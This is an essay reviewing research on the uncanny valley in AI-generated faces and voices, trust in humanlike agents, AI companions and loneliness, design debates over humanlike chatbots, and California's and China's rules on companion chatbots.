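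"Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are only somewhat better than others at spotting AI-generated ones. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Katie Gray and colleagues at British universities tested 664 participants with faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of the same generator. Without training, super-recognisers spotted 41 per cent of the fakes and people with typical ability spotted 31 per cent. About five minutes of training on flaws such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth raised the scores to 64 and 51 per cent.

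The benefits of this kind of training may not last, because it teaches people to spot the mistakes of a particular generator, in this case StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021. Newer generators make fewer mistakes, and different ones.

These results give reason to worry about artificial faces that don't seem eerie. Designers treat eeriness as a defect, but it also works as a warning. Someone who finds a profile picture slightly off has a reason to look again before sending money to the person in it. A fake face realistic enough to no longer seem eerie gives no such warning, and if it also looks a little more trustworthy than a real face, the victim may be less careful than usual. The experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because participants knew that some of the faces were fake. But no experiment had participants decide whether to trust a stranger with anything that mattered.

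### Voices

Google had the same problem with a synthetic voice. In May 2018 it demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings, by playing a recorded call to a hair salon. Duplex said "mm-hmm" and paused like a human caller, and the person who answered gave no sign of noticing anything odd. The demonstration drew both admiration and anger that Duplex had not identified itself as an automated system. Google then promised that it would.

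Duplex's engineers also found that although people expect an instant answer to a simple "hello?", a longer delay could sound more natural after a complicated sentence. Nuance Labs' test is based on the same idea. It rewards a system for replying when a person would, rather than as fast as possible.

In February 2025 the start-up Sesame published *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* and released two demonstration voices, Maya and Miles. The results of its own listening tests were more modest than the title. When people heard short clips without context, they had no clear preference between the generated speech and human recordings. When the clips followed about 90 seconds of the preceding conversation, they consistently preferred the human recordings. The generated voice could pass as human, but its delivery suited the conversation less well than a person's did. Sesame acknowledged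 that its model did not yet handle turn-taking and pacing, and expected full-duplex models to solve this.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues tested whether Miller's result for faces also holds for voices. Listeners judged 62 per cent of real voices to be human, compared with 58 per cent of clones, which are AI copies of a particular person's voice, and 41 per cent of AI voices not based on any one person. Clones can therefore pass for real voices but, unlike AI faces, do not seem more real than real ones. Listeners rated both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than human voices, and some AI voices as more trustworthy.

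None of this shows an uncanny valley for voices, and studies that directly tested for one disagree. In *The Human Takes It All*, Katharina Kühne and colleagues (2020) had 95 adults rate human voices, the voice of the robot Sophia and voices from IBM's Watson software. The more human a voice sounded, the less eerie people found it. The relationship was linear, but a study with only three kinds of voice could easily have missed a dip.

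Alexander Diel, who led the larger of the two meta-analyses of the valley, and Michael Lewis did find a curve in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley* (2024). Fifty people rated ordinary human and synthetic voices, along with distorted voices and the voices of people with speech disorders. Eeriness rose and fell with human likeness much as Mori would predict. However, when Diel and Lewis separated the synthetic voices from the human ones, the curve split into two simpler lines, neither of which had a valley. The dip had appeared because distorted or disordered human voices sound human but also wrong, so this evidence gives a company no particular reason to fear a valley as it gradually improves an ordinary synthetic voice.

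The risk may be greater when a voice comes with a face. In *A mismatch in the human realism of face and voice produces an uncanny valley* (2011), Wade Mitchell and colleagues, including MacDorman, paired a robot and a human with either a synthetic or a human voice. People found the mismatched pairs eerier than the matched ones, so the robot was eerier with a human voice than with a synthetic one. Making only the voice of a cartoonish avatar more realistic could therefore make the avatar eerier. Emma's face and voice are produced together by a single model, which should help avoid this mismatch.

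### Talking to Emma anyway

People are using Emma despite the unease about it. By 23 November, two weeks after the launch, Nuance Labs had reported more than a million conversations and 100,000 hours of use, according to *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026). These figures include Nora, a second avatar that the company released on 17 November.

The numbers are weak evidence that good conversation makes up for an eerie face. Conversations averaged about six minutes, which is long enough to satisfy curiosity or to try to make the avatar fail. The numbers don't include how many people came back, or whether those who stayed longest felt no unease to begin with. Some users had probably seen the clips and came because Emma was creepy. An experiment to test whether conversation compensates for appearance would have to keep the face the same, vary how well the avatar converses,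 and measure eeriness separately from enjoyment.

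## AI companions, trust and attachment

Mori predicted that people would recoil from something nearly human, while critics of AI companions mostly worry that people will become too fond of them. Both can be right, because most companions rely mainly on text, and nobody has demonstrated an uncanny valley for text. People who find a companion creepy can also stop using it, so long-term users are mostly people who were never put off.

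People form bonds with chatbots, and this closeness does not seem to require a perfect imitation of humans. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, describes tests by a Swiss-Dutch team in which AI-written social media posts remained systematically distinguishable from human ones.

Liking, misplaced trust and attachment are different reactions to a companion. Liking it means enjoying its company, misplaced trust means relying on it more than its reliability justifies, and attachment means wanting this particular companion and missing it when it is gone. Someone can enjoy a chatbot's jokes and ignore its medical advice, or depend on a companion that makes them miserable. Mori's affinity covers liking and perhaps part of attachment, but it has little to do with whether a companion's advice is good.

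### Eeriness and trust

If eerie machines make people wary, the valley might limit misplaced trust. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) reviewed 53 studies of the valley and trust, 41 of which tested a link between them. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 found an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, such as the user's age or the robot's job, and ten found no effect. Some studies fall into more than one group. They accepted each study's own claim to have found a valley, which is generous, since 19 of the 53 used a very limited range of robots or characters, often just two.

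The best evidence that an uncanny appearance affects trust is a 2016 experiment by Mathur and Reichling, who asked people how much of $100 in virtual money they would entrust to various robots. Participants had only the robots' faces to judge by, and they entrusted less to the nearly human ones that people also disliked. In 2021 Dai and MacDorman gave 441 people a virtual consultation with a doctor shown at five levels of realism. A 3D-animated doctor was eerier than a cartoon or a real one, but eeriness had no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the doctor's advice, while bedside manner did. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of appearance, but it seems that a good bedside manner can outweigh an eerie appearance.

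Unease may also fade quickly. In another of the reviewed studies, 48 people played a guessing game with a robot whose blended face initially made them uncomfortable. Their discomfort fell after the robot spent two minutes introducing itself.

Alipour and colleagues mainly criticise the research because about four in five studies showed people pictures, videos or transcripts instead of letting them interact with a machine. They also criticise how researchers measure trust. In 46 of the 53 studies, researchers asked people about it. Only seven studies observed behaviour, and five of those used pictures or hypothetical situations. The other two involved live interaction but assessed how competent the robot seemed rather than trust. So no study measured trust by observing how people behaved during live interaction with a machine. Only two of the 53 studies were about chatbots.

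People's stated trust can differ from their actual reliance. In a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp, people said they trusted a more humanlike adviser more, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. But in a review of chatbots and mental health, Monteith and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people lose less trust in a humanlike chatbot than in a machine-like one after it fails to understand them. If so, a humanlike manner leaves people less wary of a chatbot after its mistakes than they should be. To show misplaced trust directly, an experimenter would have to know when the chatbot was wrong and see whether people followed its advice anyway.

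### Do companions make people lonelier?

The best-known study of attachment to AI companions is Stanford's *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *The Rise of AI Companions*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 237 of them donated their chats.

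Just under 12 per cent of users named companionship as their main reason for using their chatbots, but about half described them with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48), although more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being (0.27). The link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots heavily or told them more about themselves, but only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for use, not when they identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a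 chatbot, and *The Rise of AI Companions* reports no sign that it made up for having fewer close relationships.

Diyi Yang, who led the research group, told Stanford HAI that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", a line Courquet-Lesaulnier repeats in her criticism of Emma. The claim goes further than the data. The researchers surveyed people only once, and they measured well-being with a broad questionnaire about thriving, not loneliness alone. Unhappy people may also be more likely to look for a companion, as the researchers acknowledge.

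Some of the same researchers have since followed users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start predicted more companionship and self-disclosure a year on, so attachment can grow out of ordinary use. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. It had a small indirect link, of two or three hundredths of a standard deviation, because heavy early users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users were slightly worse off. Time spent with other people in person explained most of the association. However, the study measured that time in the same survey as later well-being, so people may have gone out less because they felt worse. Almost two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out.

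Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment in which nearly 300 first-term students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The AI companion did no better or worse than the journal.

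Other evidence is more favourable to companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reaches the conclusion in its title, and also reports that people expressed loneliness in about 5 per cent of 3,201 conversations on a companion app. But a companion could comfort someone for an evening and still leave them lonelier after a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots for company and may have become lonelier as a result.

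It is not clear that human likeness is to blame. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time socialising. Yet 84 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI. A completely impersonal assistant could have displaced those conversations too.

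A body or a face may still strengthen a companion's effects. Petrova (2026) reports, in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, that both effects were larger with augmented reality than with plain text. In *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis of studies of older people, physical robots seemed to relieve loneliness somewhat more than software did, although that comparison was exploratory. Neither result suggests that people recoil as a companion becomes more lifelike.

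### Do people want humanlike companions?

Some studies suggest that people prefer less human likeness, but only one of them invokes the uncanny valley. ScienceBlog's *We may not be ready for realistic robot companions* describes an experiment by Kelly Merrill and colleagues, who showed 106 students a five-minute clip from the television drama *Black Mirror*. In the clip, a lonely woman talks to an AI companion called Ash, which is only a voice in one version and a realistic android in the other. Students who felt that the voice was present were more likely to recommend it to lonely people, but a stronger sense of the android's presence made no difference.

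Merrill suggested that the android fell into the uncanny valley. That is possible, but the researchers did not ask students to explain their answers. The android also looked entirely human because a human actor played it, and the students were judging a fictional character's companion rather than using one themselves.

In Singapore, researchers had 140 people aged 60 to 89 try Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a friendly local woman. Those who thought it more humanlike were less inclined to use it, while those who found it authentic and the conversation reciprocal were more inclined to, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026). The headline overstates the finding, because everyone used the same chatbot and nobody chose between a humanlike companion and a plainer one. The finding seems to conflict with a 2020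 study in the trust review, in which younger adults liked robot faces less as they became nearly human but people over 60 did not.

There is much more evidence for text. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) score how human a passage sounds by using a language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely the passage is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. Across more than 400,000 examples from datasets of user preferences and conversations, people tended to prefer the less humanlike answer. They found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy, and "I can imagine that feeling" misleading.

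Those complaints are about padding and dishonesty rather than eeriness. Most of the data also come from people comparing single answers from general assistants. A person who prefers the plainer of two answers about a drug dosage might still want warmth from a companion. Even so, Cheng and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to sound less human without making it perform worse, so developers can choose whether to give it a humanlike tone.

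### The argument over design

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT and the author of *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". According to Kitson, she warns that people who feel a connection with a robot come to believe it is alive and loves them. She is most concerned about children, and cites interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the phone.

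Users reply that chatbots comfort them whether or not the empathy is real. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) spoke to Vera, a 44-year-old with an autoimmune disorder. She is in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though she had not set out to find a companion. Her husband works a lot and her friends live abroad, and she says that without the chatbot she would be talking to herself or her dogs. The psychologist Agnieszka Piotrowska told Tait that insulting people for having AI companions could do more psychological damage than the companions do.

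This is the best case for companions, because it compares them with what somebody would otherwise have and not with an ideal friend. Companions might also let shy people practise conversation. But the benefits may go mainly to people who are already well connected. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises a paper by researchers in Singapore who argue that such people can use a companion for practice, while isolated people risk using it as a replacement for human contact. The Stanford data fit the claim about isolated people only loosely, since the link between companionship and low well-being was about the same for people with small and large social networks. The British Columbia experiment also suggests that the alternative to a chatbot can be as simple as a stranger willing to text back.

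People can become attached to a chatbot without being isolated. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, the chatbot said it did not know whether it had an inner life. He then gave it a novel he was writing, and found its response so sensitive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia, and wrote that he hid his doubts about its consciousness for fear of hurting its feelings.

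Claude had no face or voice, and by Dawkins's account it inspired affection and no eeriness. Its apparent understanding of his book moved him, and Claude had not claimed to be conscious, so a rule against chatbots claiming feelings would not have prevented his reaction.

In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick calls this a delusion, known as the "ELIZA effect". ELIZA was a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. One version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Feeling understood is poor evidence of a mind, because ELIZA produced the same feeling with a small dictionary and a few rules. But the comparison can't settle whether a far more complex system has any experience.

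In an August 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned companies against building "seemingly conscious AI", meaning AI that has a convincing personality and a long memory and claims to have experiences. He thinks the illusion of consciousness would lead people to campaign for AI rights, and that companies should design AI to serve people rather than to be a person.

One difficulty with Suleyman's policy is that memory and a consistent personality also make an assistant useful. Another is that training a system to deny having feelings makes its denials worthless as evidence, so the policy would help to hide any experiences an AI did have. But a system trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so its claims to have them are weak evidence too. This favours systems that express uncertainty, although Dawkins's case suggests that people can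 find such uncertainty very charming.

In a 2025 paper, Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West described both benefits and dangers of what they call anthropomorphic conversational agents. A system that adapts to its listener can make medical or legal information easier to understand, but the same ability makes it good at persuading and deceiving people on a large scale. They have proposed testing and rating how humanlike systems are, so that regulators could set different limits for different uses and age groups. That seems sensible, although a single rating would have to combine features that affect people in different ways.

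### Mori's advice as a rule for software

Nobody has measured where Mori's first peak lies for software, but his advice to stop there might translate like this:

| Feature | Stopping at the first peak | Going further |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An invented product name | A human name with a life story |
| Voice | Pleasant but recognisably synthetic | Breaths, hesitations or a tremble |
| Face | A cartoon or none | A photorealistic person |
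| Memory | Notes the user can read and delete | Talk of a shared past |
| Feelings | Responding to the user's | Claiming its own |

Several items in the right-hand column are already established techniques. Monteith and colleagues list human names, voices that tremble to evoke empathy, and replies delayed to look as if someone is typing. These mostly just create a false impression, so designers would lose little by dropping them. Dropping claims to feelings also fits the experiment with the AI counsellor Cure, in which the machine-like version did best when it talked about other people's troubles.

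Memory is the hardest feature to place. It makes a companion more helpful and probably more difficult to leave, whatever the companion looks like.

Mori's advice can make a product less creepy and less deceptive, but it gives no reason to expect that people will depend on the product less. Mori wanted designers to avoid eeriness while keeping affinity high, and high affinity is what worries Turkle. A cartoon companion with a friendly voice might sit on the first peak of Mori's curve and be easier to grow attached to as a result. People confided in ELIZA, which was far less humanlike.

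Telling people that they are talking to AI has a similar limit. Disclosure is essential when they might otherwise be fooled, as with a telephone call or a realistic face, and Nuance Labs' rule that Emma must never claim to be human is a good one. But people can care about software even when they know what it is, and Weizenbaum's secretary, Dawkins and Vera all knew that they were talking to software. A child who thinks there is a person inside the phone may also not understand the disclosure.

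### Laws on humanlike AI

Under California's companion chatbot law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. The law also requires procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

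In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed going further in draft measures on humanlike interactive services. The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally through text, sound or images. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and human intervention when a user threatened suicide. It also barred providers from designing services to replace human relationships or create emotional dependence.

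Neither California's law nor the Chinese draft limits how human a companion may look or sound. This is reasonable if the main danger is attachment, since people can become attached to plain text. The Chinese draft's ban on designing for dependence addresses that danger most directly, but it would be difficult to enforce because a company can say that it gave its companion a long memory and a warm manner to make it more helpful. This may well be true even if those features also make users dependent.
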